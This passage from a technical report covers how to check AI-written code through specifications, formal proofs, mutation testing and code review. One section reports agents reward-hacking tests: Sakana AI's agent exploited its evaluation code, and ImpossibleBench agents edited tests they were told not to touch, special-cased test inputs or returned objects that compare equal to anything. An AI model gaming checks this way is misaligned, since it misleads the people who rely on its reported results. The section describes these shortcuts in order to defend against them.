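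*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from 2025 or earlier write Rocq specifications for 164 short Python exercises. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every known correct output and couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the exercises.

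That figure probably understates the quality of the specifications. Even when the specifications were written by human experts, Gemini 3 Pro could prove for only 30% of them that they accepted all the right outputs, so most of the failures probably came from the proofs. Every model-written specification that accepted all the right outputs also passed the test with wrong ones, so overly weak specifications weren't the main problem in these simple exercises. However, a model chose which wrong outputs to try to prove acceptable, and it may have missed some.

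Experts make mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues used three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, to examine CLEVER's human-written specifications. They found 80 of the 161 to be arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the mistake was in how someone had expressed the idea in Lean. The most common was writing "and" instead of "implies". Suppose the rule is that an overdrawn account pays a fee:

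- Right: the account is overdrawn *implies* the program charges a fee
- Wrong: the account is overdrawn *and* the program charges a fee

The wrong version is false for every account in credit, so no program can meet it. A failed proof might reveal this kind of mistake, but a specification that is too weak is easier to satisfy than the right one. De Moura argues that attempting a proof reveals wrong assumptions, but in this study it exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For 34 of the others, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved that they met the flawed specification.

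Comparing each specification with one that a model had written independently exposed most of the mistakes. A team could do the same by having two models, or a person and a model, each write a specification from the same description. If an agent can't prove the two equivalent, it can look for a case where they differ. Someone who knows the business can then decide what should happen in that case without reading Lean.

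The agents' own specifications were much better than CLEVER's score suggests. The agents judged up to 98.8% of them to be valid readings of the description, and the researchers checked those judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 produced both a valid specification and a proved program for 96.2% of tasks, excluding four that were impossible for other reasons. But some descriptions were ambiguous, and for 13 tasks the agents and the human had chosen different, equally defensible meanings. A bank's undocumented rules would leave much more open to interpretation.

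### Languages and chips without a formal definition

Proving code correct requires a mathematical definition of what the program's instructions do, as well as a specification. Many rare languages lack such a definition. *K-ESBMC* (2026) presents one for Ladder Diagram, a graphical language for industrial controllers. COBOL, Fortran and Ascend C seem to have none in common use that is complete enough for routine proofs.

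A team can sometimes avoid the problem by proving properties of the compiled program. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) compares C and Rust code in an intermediate form that compilers for both languages produce. Some Fortran compilers produce this form too. For COBOL, the free compiler GnuCOBOL translates programs into C, which has well-developed proof tools. But a proof about that C code would apply to the program as GnuCOBOL interprets it, and the bank's mainframe compiler may treat some statements differently.

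Otherwise, someone has to write the definition. A model can draft it, but the team then has to check the draft against the real compiler or chip, much as it would check a simulator. The team needs an expert for this only when the language or chip changes, not each time an agent writes a program.

### GPU kernels

Kernels are probably the best candidates for proof, because they are short and often have exact definitions. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a system that proves kernels for graphics chips equivalent to their PyTorch versions:

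1. Experts define the chip and the operations of its language in Lean, once per language. They test each definition on a real chip with random numbers.
2. A conversion program, with no language model involved, turns the kernel into Lean.
3. The system proves that the kernel has no data race, which occurs when one thread writes to a memory location while another uses it, with nothing to fix the order. An agent helps if the automatic proof fails.
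4. An agent divides the kernel into segments and proves that they are equivalent to the whole.
5. An agent proves that the segments compute what the PyTorch version defines.

The open model GLM 5.3 completed the proof for 10 of 12 simple kernels in Nvidia's low-level language, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all five kernels that combined several operations. When the researchers planted mistakes in working kernels, the system rejected all 42 faulty versions. It also rejects correct kernels if the agent runs out of time or money, as happened with the other two simple kernels.

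The system also verified nine of ten kernels based on widely used open-source libraries. In the tenth, one thread could read a value while another was overwriting it. The kernel then discarded that value, so its results were correct and testing them would not have revealed the race. The researchers had to adapt the kernels before verifying them, for instance by treating a 64-bit position as a 32-bit one. A proof about the adapted kernel may not hold for the original if an array is very large.

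LARK also assumes exact arithmetic, so it would accept a softmax kernel that doesn't subtract m and overflows on the real chip. The proof doesn't cover rounding or access to memory outside the space reserved for the kernel. The team still has to run numerical tests.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) includes 32-bit arithmetic in its proofs. Agents wrote 30 CUDA kernels, used Lean to prove that the kernels matched their PyTorch versions, and used VerCors to prove that threads didn't interfere with each other or use memory they shouldn't. With Claude Opus 5, all 30 kernels passed the Lean proof, 23 passed the VerCors proof and 22 passed both. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 11 passed both.

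The proof attempts exposed errors that ordinary tests would probably miss. Computers store both a positive and a negative zero, and one kernel returned negative zero where PyTorch returns positive zero. A softmax kernel ignored NaN, the marker for an undefined result, when finding the largest number, while PyTorch passes NaN on so that later steps can detect it.

These proofs treat the exponential function as a black box. They require both versions to apply it to the same number, so they would fail for the softmax kernel that doesn't subtract m. But they assume that the function returns the same value in both versions. A new chip may calculate exponentials differently from the processor that runs the reference, and the team would then need a separate test of whether the outputs match within a tolerance.

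Agents have become easier to use for such proofs. Simply prompting a model to use formal tools failed badly in Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues' *ProofWright* (2025), so the researchers gave the model examples and notes from earlier attempts. Browne and colleagues needed only to include brief advice in the prompt. Volta, from Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues' *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), can check matrix multiplications and other kernels automatically, without a language model.

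All these results are for graphics chips. Supporting an NPU would take more than a new list of operations, because LARK divides a kernel into phases that end when all the threads have finished, and it rejects operations that continue in the background. Ascend kernels normally depend on such operations to copy the next tile. The vendor is in the best position to write a model that covers them, and its customers could then use that model for every kernel.

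### Industrial controllers

Model checking suits controllers because their programs repeat a short cycle. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) notes that PLCverif, a model-checking tool from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has been in production use since 2019. Engineers can state common requirements by choosing ready-made patterns instead of writing formulas.

Two projects from 2024 connected such tools to language models. In LLM4PLC, a language model writes the program, a compiler checks its syntax and a model checker tests its properties. Errors go back to the language model, and an engineer can guide the corrections. Agents4PLC divides the work among several agents and uses PLCverif for the proofs. Its published results are hard to confirm. The details needed to rerun Agents4PLC weren't available, so *AutoPLC* (2024) used only the reported figures for its comparison.

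*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC. Engineers first reviewed them and found mistakes in the expected properties of 43. After corrections, the new system passed 72.6% of the tasks on average across seven models, compared with 63.9% for the best older system. But a pass required the model checker to confirm only 80% of a task's properties. If a task has five properties, a program can violate one and still pass, even if that property requires a robot to stay still while its safety door is open. For real machines, the team should require every safety property to hold.

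These tasks also test each program on its own. Tu and colleagues tried 65 further tasks in which the code had to work inside a larger project. They compared its outputs with those of hidden reference programs, and the average score was 52.2 out of 100. The connections between parts of a program can fail even when each part meets its own properties.

Whoever writes the properties should not rely on the agent's description of the equipment, which may be wrong, as in the gripper example. An engineer who knows the machine can supply the right order of events without knowing the programming language.

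### Translated programs

Equivalence checking can also replace some of the comparison runs in a migration. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) had models translate 115 small programs that run inside the Linux kernel from C to Rust. The system compiles both versions to the same kind of low-level code and represents their inputs as symbols instead of particular values. A solver looks for inputs that make their results differ. The system proved 109 of the translations equivalent to the originals.

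When the system found a difference between the C and Rust versions, either could be at fault. One C program copied 4,096 bytes for every file name, however short, and exposed whatever came next in memory. A Rust version that copied only the name was safer but not equivalent to the original. The system had a model decide whether each difference came from the translation or from a bug in the original. An agent repaired the translation errors, while suspected bugs stopped the process and went into a report. This process found nine bugs in the original programs, and their developers have fixed eight.

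The final proofs don't cover runs that trigger such a bug in the original. They also can't show whether the original did what its author intended.

These programs were unusually suitable for proof because Linux accepts only programs it can confirm will finish within a limited number of steps. Even so, three were too complex for the system to reach a result, and it could verify only parts of three others. A COBOL program that runs to tens of thousands of lines and uses files and database calls probably can't be verified this way yet. A bank could prove that its interest routine is equivalent to a simple version and use differential testing for the rest of the program.

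A proof can also cover one useful property instead of full equivalence. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude translated zlib, a common compression library, from C to Lean with little human guidance. It then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This guarantee is valuable because losing data is the worst thing a compression program can do. But a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The experiment therefore also relied on zlib's existing tests, which the Lean version passed.

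### What a proof costs

The usual historical comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann notes that it had 8,700 lines of C by 2009, and that proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of a specialist's work for each line of code.

Browne and colleagues' run with Claude Opus 5 took about nine hours on one workstation, or about 25 minutes for each of the 22 kernels that passed both proofs, including the time spent on failures. The comparison with an operating system is rough, because an operating system has many interacting parts and these kernels are small and separate. The nine hours also exclude the time the researchers spent building the tools and writing the definitions.

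Proofs haven't necessarily become shorter. In one of Ganguly and colleagues' examples, a 55-line Rust program needed a proof file of 1,167 lines, about 21 for each line of code. Having a model write the proofs saves people work, but it still uses a lot of computing. The five combined kernels that Zhang and colleagues verified with Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens each. An agent may also have to redo much of a proof when the code changes.

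People still have to write and review the specification. Experts needed several person-weeks to do this for the 164 specifications that Yang, Li and colleagues used, or roughly an hour for each short exercise. Specifying a kernel that performs a standard operation takes less work, because the operation's definition already exists. For the bank's program, most of the time would go into finding out what the rules are.

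## Testing whether the checks would catch a fault

When code passes a check, whether a comparison run, physical test, simulator or proof, either the code is right or the check couldn't have detected what is wrong with it. A team can find out which is more likely by running the same check on code it knows is wrong. If that code also passes, the first pass is only weak evidence that the original code is right.

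*Mutation testing comes to DAML* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example in DAML, a little-used language for contracts between companies. A buyer sets money aside, and both buyer and seller must approve its release. The only test has both of them approve and confirms that the payment goes through. Because the test triggers every action in the contract, the coverage report shows 100%. Trail of Bits' tool made seven copies of the contract, each with one small change. The test passed on four of them, including one that let the seller release the money alone. Anyone who knows the business rule can see that this is wrong, and the changed line is short enough to explain to someone who has never used DAML.

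### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing means planting faults in code on purpose to see how many the checks catch. It works with any automatic check:

1. Run the checks on the unchanged code and confirm that they pass.
2. Make many copies of the code, each with one small change, such as a minus instead of a plus or a deleted line. Discard any copy that doesn't compile.
3. Run the checks on each copy. If any check fails, count the fault as caught.
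4. Inspect the misses and discard changes that can't affect the result.
5. Write a test for each remaining miss.

*Syntax Is All You Need* (Deb, Jain and colleagues, 2024) shows that software can plant most of the usual faults with search and replace alone. The paper's tool has about 2,200 lines of Python and fewer than 500 lines of rules for over a dozen languages. It also gave useful results in Haskell, for which it had no special rules. Some replacements produce invalid code, which the compiler rejects. COBOL would need a few extra rules because it can express operations in words. One rule could swap `GREATER THAN` and `LESS THAN`, and another could delete `ROUNDED`.

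Suppose the bank tests its Java interest program only on balances of $1,200, $6,000 and $12,000:

| Planted change | Result | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 241 instead of 240 | Caught | Every payment changes | None |
| Round to the nearest cent instead of dropping the fraction | Missed | All three payments are whole dollars | Add a balance of $10,000 |
| Delete the line that skips closed accounts | Missed | The file has no closed account | Add one |
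| Pay interest on balances of zero or more, not just above zero | Missed | A zero balance earns nothing either way | Discard the change |

The last change produces an equivalent mutant, a copy that behaves exactly like the original. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of planted changes produce equivalent mutants. No program can identify all of them, so a person has to judge some, but this can be quick. When Trail of Bits ran its highest-priority changes on an open-source DAML program, the tests missed seven. It took minutes to determine that three had no effect or were in code that could never run, and that the other four revealed missing tests.

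Computing time can be a larger burden, since every copy needs its own run. Ferenczi and colleagues' comparison took 12 minutes, so running it in full on all 450 of their planted faults, one after another, would take 90 hours. A team can stop each run at the first difference, spread the runs over several computers, or plant fewer faults. Google plants at most one per line, and only in lines that a developer has just changed and the tests already execute. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) found that the limit of one per line loses little, because in more than 90% of lines with several planted faults, the tests caught either all of them or none.

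### One hundred planted faults

Suppose a team plants 100 faults and its checks catch 82. Of the 18 they miss, six don't change what the code does, so the checks caught 82 of 94 real faults, or 87%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 79–93%. Each of the other 12 misses reveals a missing test. Once the team adds those tests, the checks will catch all 94 faults, but that result won't show how well they catch others, because the team wrote the new tests for faults it already knew about. To measure that, it would have to plant new faults.

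The 87% catch rate applies to small, random changes to existing code. It doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent made, and the checks may catch a very different share of those. Checks with a high average can also miss one kind of fault entirely. Ferenczi and colleagues' comparison, for example, missed every planted rounding or precision fault, so a bank should look at each kind of fault separately.

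To test whether the checks would catch a rule the agent left out, the team can remove that rule from a copy of the old program, if the program still runs. Planting faults in the agent's code can't test this, because that code has no line for the missing rule. For example, the team can delete the exemption for suspended accounts from a copy of the COBOL program, then compare the copy with the original on the usual test inputs. If all the outputs match, the comparison would also have missed the omission in the Java version.

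The same idea works for a proof. If an agent can still prove the theorem after someone deletes a line of code that matters, the specification is too weak to cover what that line does.

### How well planted faults predict real ones

In the largest study, Petrović and colleagues at Google examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had already fixed. They planted small changes in the faulty code, in the lines that the fix later touched. For 70% of the bugs, the tests that came with the fix caught at least one planted change that the existing tests had missed. A developer who had seen that change and written a test for it would have had a good chance of finding the bug. Measuring coverage would not have helped, because the existing tests already ran that code.

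The researchers examined 50 of the bugs in the other 30%. Stronger or additional kinds of planted change might have matched 27 of them. No obvious kind of change would have matched the remaining 23, which included subtle configuration errors and mistakes in a protocol. Mutation testing can help show whether a program calculates interest on a 360-day year correctly, but not whether the bank should be using a 365-day year. The study covered only C++, Java, Python and Go, so the 70% may not hold for an agent's mistakes in COBOL.

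*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied tests written by 11 models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When working from the corrected code, models whose tests caught more planted faults also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among tests by the same model, the relationship was weak. The share of planted faults caught is therefore a reasonable way to choose a model for writing tests, but a poor way to rank two sets of tests from one model. Coverage may be even less useful. Its correlation with the share of planted faults caught was only 0.11 in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026).

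Mutation testing assumes that the original code is correct. Suppose the agent's program should drop fractions of a cent from interest but rounds to the nearest cent instead, and its test expects the rounded amount, $41.67. A planted change that makes the program drop the fraction corrects the amount to $41.66. The test then fails, and this counts as a catch. Tests that expect wrong results can therefore still get a high score.

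Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often model-written tests require faulty behaviour. They planted faults in past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests required the faulty behaviour, while 2.4–4.8% exposed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the tests that required a fault still did so. Anyone who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

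A check can also miss a fault because it takes its expected value from the code it is testing. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes an air traffic simulator in which waiting aircraft fly an oval. A planted fault made the oval 24% too narrow. A test that allowed only a 6% error still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function. Taking the speed from the published procedure instead exposed 8 more of the 46 planted faults in that part of the program. This is one system studied by its own developer, but the mistake is easy to make, and a reviewer can look for it by checking where each expected value comes from.

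### Planted faults and AI-written tests

Tests written by AI agents can miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete sets of tests. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the planted faults and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, although about 95% of their tests were valid. Both models could also use the same specifications to write programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Giving agents a working copy of the application didn't raise their scores, so the main problem was probably their choice of inputs. For example, one command had to accept several files, but the planted fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used two and caught it.

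These low scores don't show that agents write worse tests than people, because the benchmark is built so that its own tests catch every planted fault, and most of the faults affect only one of those tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), human tests caught 57% of planted faults on average, while Claude's caught 75%, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) also undid real bug fixes to see whether the tests would fail, and found the AI-written tests no weaker than the human ones. These results are all for common languages, so a team using a rare one has to measure its own tests.

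Companies already use planted faults to improve tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system at Meta in which one agent plants faults related to a particular concern, another looks for changes that have no effect, and a third writes tests to catch the rest. Faults written by a model can be more realistic than those made by search and replace, and earlier research cited in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* found them 1.8 times as good at detecting real faults. But a model may overlook the same mistakes when it plants faults as when it writes code. A team could use fixed rules for most of the faults, then add some from a model and any real mistakes that agents have made in the team's code.

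### Confirming that a benchmark uses the code

A large scientific program may take too long to run for hundreds of planted faults. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, used a cheaper version when agents translated parts of MCFM, a Fortran program that predicts the results of particle collisions, into C++. A translated file had to pass two checks:

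1. Change something in the file and confirm that the benchmark's result changes.
2. Restore the file and confirm that the result matches the Fortran program's within a fixed tolerance.

Without the first check, a file that the benchmark never uses would automatically pass the second. The researchers label such files "translated but not verified" so the next person knows that a successful run is no evidence about those files.

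One file shows why the label is useful. It defines four levels of numerical precision, and the Fortran program uses it in more than 200 files. Some agents translated the levels into real C++ number types. Others wrote plain integers instead of types, and one of those agents copied the wrong integers. Every version passed all the benchmarks because the translated code never referred to these definitions. Changing them would not have affected any result, so the first check would have shown that the benchmarks couldn't verify the file. But code translated later might use the definitions and fail.

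The first check shows only that the benchmark depends on something in the file. A file with ten formulas could pass even if the benchmark depends on only one of them, so in important files the team needs to change each formula separately. Doubling a coefficient may crash the program, which reveals little about how the benchmark would respond to a subtle error. The team can instead change the coefficient by 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, and note the smallest change that pushes the result outside the tolerance. If the benchmark still passes with a 1% change, it can't confirm that the coefficient is right to within 1%.

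### What a clean run of random tests shows

Once a team knows that its check can fail, a long run without failures becomes useful evidence. The 95% limit of 3/n, used earlier for the C compiler, shows how strong that evidence is. If the program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

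If 3,000 inputs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. For a bank with a million accounts, a 0.1% failure rate could still mean 1,000 wrong payments a month.

As with the compiler, the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one account in 100,000 is suspended and has a pending order to disconnect. A random sample of 3,000 accounts has about a 3% chance of including at least one such account, so the program could get every such case wrong and still pass every test. To get the same limit for these accounts, the bank would need to test a separate sample of 3,000 of them.

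The formula also assumes that the check detects every wrong output. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If it detects them all and one of the 3,000 inputs fails, the limit is about 0.16%. After the agent has fixed the fault, the team should start again with 3,000 new inputs, because the agent has fitted the program to at least one of the old ones.

### Code that passes without doing the task

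An agent can also fit its program to the tests on purpose. AI researchers call this reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting how the score is calculated. In 2025, the company Sakana AI announced large speedups for CUDA kernels written by its agent. It later acknowledged that the agent had exploited weaknesses in the evaluation code, so some kernels had passed without doing all the work.

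*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. The researchers changed tests to contradict the task description, so that a test might require 3 when the right answer was 2. They told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In large software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks when one test was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short exercises with one wrong test.

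The agents used four methods. Some edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Some recognised the test input and returned the answer the test required. Some returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Others counted the test's calls to the program and changed the answer based on the count.

Some of the cheating may reflect confusion about what the researchers wanted. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests. The wording mattered less in large projects, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

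More recent rates of reward hacking vary widely. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid, and asking for valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The two benchmarks offer different shortcuts, so their results don't show a trend. A team should assume that an agent may use a shortcut if one is available.

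### Closing the shortcuts

Asking an agent not to cheat is useful but not enough, so the team also has to make cheating difficult.

| Shortcut | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the expected answers | Hidden tests, with new inputs after submission | Mistakes on kinds of input that nobody generates |
| Changing the tests or the scoring | Run a clean copy that the agent can't edit | Code that interferes with the checking program while it runs |
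| Returning an object that claims to equal anything | Save the output as plain data and compare it in a separate program | Wrong values within the tolerance |
| Calling the old program or a ready-made library | Allow only listed calls and remove everything else | A permitted call that does most of the work |

Hidden tests had the strongest effect in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. They reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. A team can let the agent read one set of tests while it works and keep another hidden for the final decision. If the program passes every visible test but only 80% of hidden ones drawn the same way, the agent has probably fitted it to the visible tests. The hidden set becomes less useful with repeated use, because the agent learns something about it from every reported failure.

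New test cases are easy to produce when the old program or a simple Python version can supply the answers. The bank can generate 3,000 accounts after the agent has submitted its work, which makes a stored list of answers useless. But a Java program that secretly passes each account to the old COBOL program would still give the right answer every time, so the bank should run the Java version on a computer that doesn't have the COBOL program or a connection to it.

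Kernels need the same precaution. A kernel that calls the chip maker's finished matrix multiplication gives the right answer, but the agent hasn't written the multiplication itself. The team should list the calls that a kernel may make and reject any others, as Hammond and colleagues did. It should also fill the output memory with meaningless values, then run the kernel before the reference. Otherwise, the right answer may still be in memory from the reference run, and a kernel that does nothing could appear correct and extremely fast.

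Software should enforce these limits, because agents don't reliably follow limits in a prompt. In the MCFM project, Dhruv and colleagues limited each phase of work to 30 steps. One agent took 67 steps when the limit was only in the prompt, but none exceeded it once the software enforced it. Making the tests read-only similarly stops agents from editing them, but not from recognising test inputs.

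Letting agents stop and ask for human help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests in large projects fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A request for help may also alert the team to a faulty test.

The team can test its defences against cheating by submitting programs that cheat, just as it tests its checks by planting faults. One program could do nothing, another could return stored answers, and a third could call the old program. If any of them passes, the team should close that gap before accepting the agent's work.

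## Dividing review between AI models, non-specialists and the few experts

Even good automatic checks leave some code untested, and someone has to review it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. Of those surveyed, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% said they understand what a change is for without following every detail. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45%, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that human review can't keep up.

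A team with few experts can pass some of this work to AI models and to colleagues who don't know the language. It first needs to know what each kind of reviewer tends to miss.

### What people miss

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) writes that it makes people accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the machine didn't flag. Spinellis adds that AI-written code is harder to review because it looks plausible even when it is wrong.

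*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted problems, from untidy structure to wrong logic. The developers found a median of 50% of the problems, whether they worked alone or started from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's review covered 42% of the problems on average, and the developers mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. When they started from a review that listed every planted problem, they usually reported them all but saved no time, because they still had to check each comment. GPT-4 is now old, and a better AI reviewer would raise the result. But people will probably still look mainly where the AI points, so the paper suggests showing them the AI's comments only after they have written their own.

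People also have trouble judging tests. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that states what must be true of the result). Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They rated their confidence at about four out of five in both cases. Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy, and those that left out a condition made people more confident than no explanation did. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

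Labelling code as AI-written is not a reliable way to improve review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners, who spent up to 60% longer on complex code with an AI label but didn't read it more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many faults they found. A label can also put people off good code. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two AI-written security fixes, then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of them. Most ignored the information, but some switched to the "human" fix.

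No study seems to have measured how many more faults people miss when they review code in a language they don't know. Tufano and colleagues gave developers only code in languages they had experience with, and Kaufman and colleagues required participants to be able to read Python. The closest evidence is a pilot in which professional developers reviewed scientists' code, described in *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (Petre, 2013). The scientists appreciated the reviews, but the developers felt limited by their unfamiliarity with the science. A team can measure the effect among its own reviewers by giving them a few changes with known faults, mixed with correct ones.

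### How AI reviewers are trained and judged

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer that OpenAI built that year. Contractors inserted bugs into code, then rated several critiques of it on whether they caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems or invented problems. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. OpenAI reported that, for bugs ChatGPT had made itself, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because they contained fewer trivial complaints and fewer invented problems.

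An AI reviewer that reports every suspicion catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI handled this trade-off in a later reviewer, which it trained as part of its coding model Codex. They wanted the reviewer to comment only when the comment was worth a developer's time:

value of a comment = P × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

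Here P is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose a correct comment saves 120 minutes of later repairs, checking it takes 10 minutes, and the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another 5 minutes. The comment is worth making if P is above 12%. If only an expert can check it and needs an hour, P has to be above 52%. A team with few experts should therefore ask its AI reviewer for fewer, more certain comments. An hour is a plausible checking time. Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title, recalls dismissing several of the reviewer's comments and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right.

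The Codex reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. In use at OpenAI, 52.7% of its comments led the author to change the code. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because an author can follow a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Codex both writes and reviews code, so it could miss its own mistakes or learn to write code that its reviews don't flag. Trębacz and colleagues had seen no sign that its reviews were becoming less effective.

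More recent AI reviewers catch most known bugs in common languages. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. In its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per review, while a model from five months earlier identified 47.7%. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, so together they would have caught 82.1%. The share of all bugs caught is probably lower, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found. It also doesn't measure false alarms.

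Scores fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The agents also accepted written descriptions of the code as accurate. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behavior. A team can reduce this risk by giving the AI reviewer the specification and leaving out the writing agent's account of its own work.

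### Reviewing a language the model writes badly

No study seems to have tested whether an AI model can usefully review code in a language it writes badly. It might be able to, because finding one mistake takes less work than getting everything right. Trębacz and colleagues found that their AI reviewer caught many known serious problems with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. But a model that hasn't learned that COBOL drops surplus decimals can't write an interest calculation correctly or detect the mistake in review.

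In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), IBM Research reported that four AI reviewers IBM used in production found only about 45–63% of the errors in 100 AI-written COBOL programs. When IBM added a checking program's findings to the reviewer's prompt as hints, the best combination found 74%. A bank's checking program could, for example, list every calculation without the word `ROUNDED`, and the model could then compare each one with the account terms. Newer models that are better at COBOL would probably find more errors.

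False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed faults in some specialised languages. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. Each model judged 114 faulty modules and 114 correct ones without running them. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. They often misapplied Verilog's rules or invented requirements.

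The table shows how these error rates would affect a team whose agent submits 40 changes a week, of which 12%, or 4.8 on average, are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty code missed | Correct code rejected | Changes flagged each week | Share of flagged changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 9 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 15 | 31% |
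| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 25 | 19% |

An expert who can read ten changes a week could check everything the first two models flag, but not everything the other two flag. With GPT-4.1, four out of five flagged changes would contain correct code. All four models would probably do worse in practice, because most of the faulty modules came from older and weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

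How a team asks for a review also affects its accuracy. When Mahmud had models explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the model nearly always repeated itself. People should also read the comments on changes that the AI reviewer approves. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a small Claude model approved 28 wrong changes in one setting, even though 16 of its reviews had named the fault.

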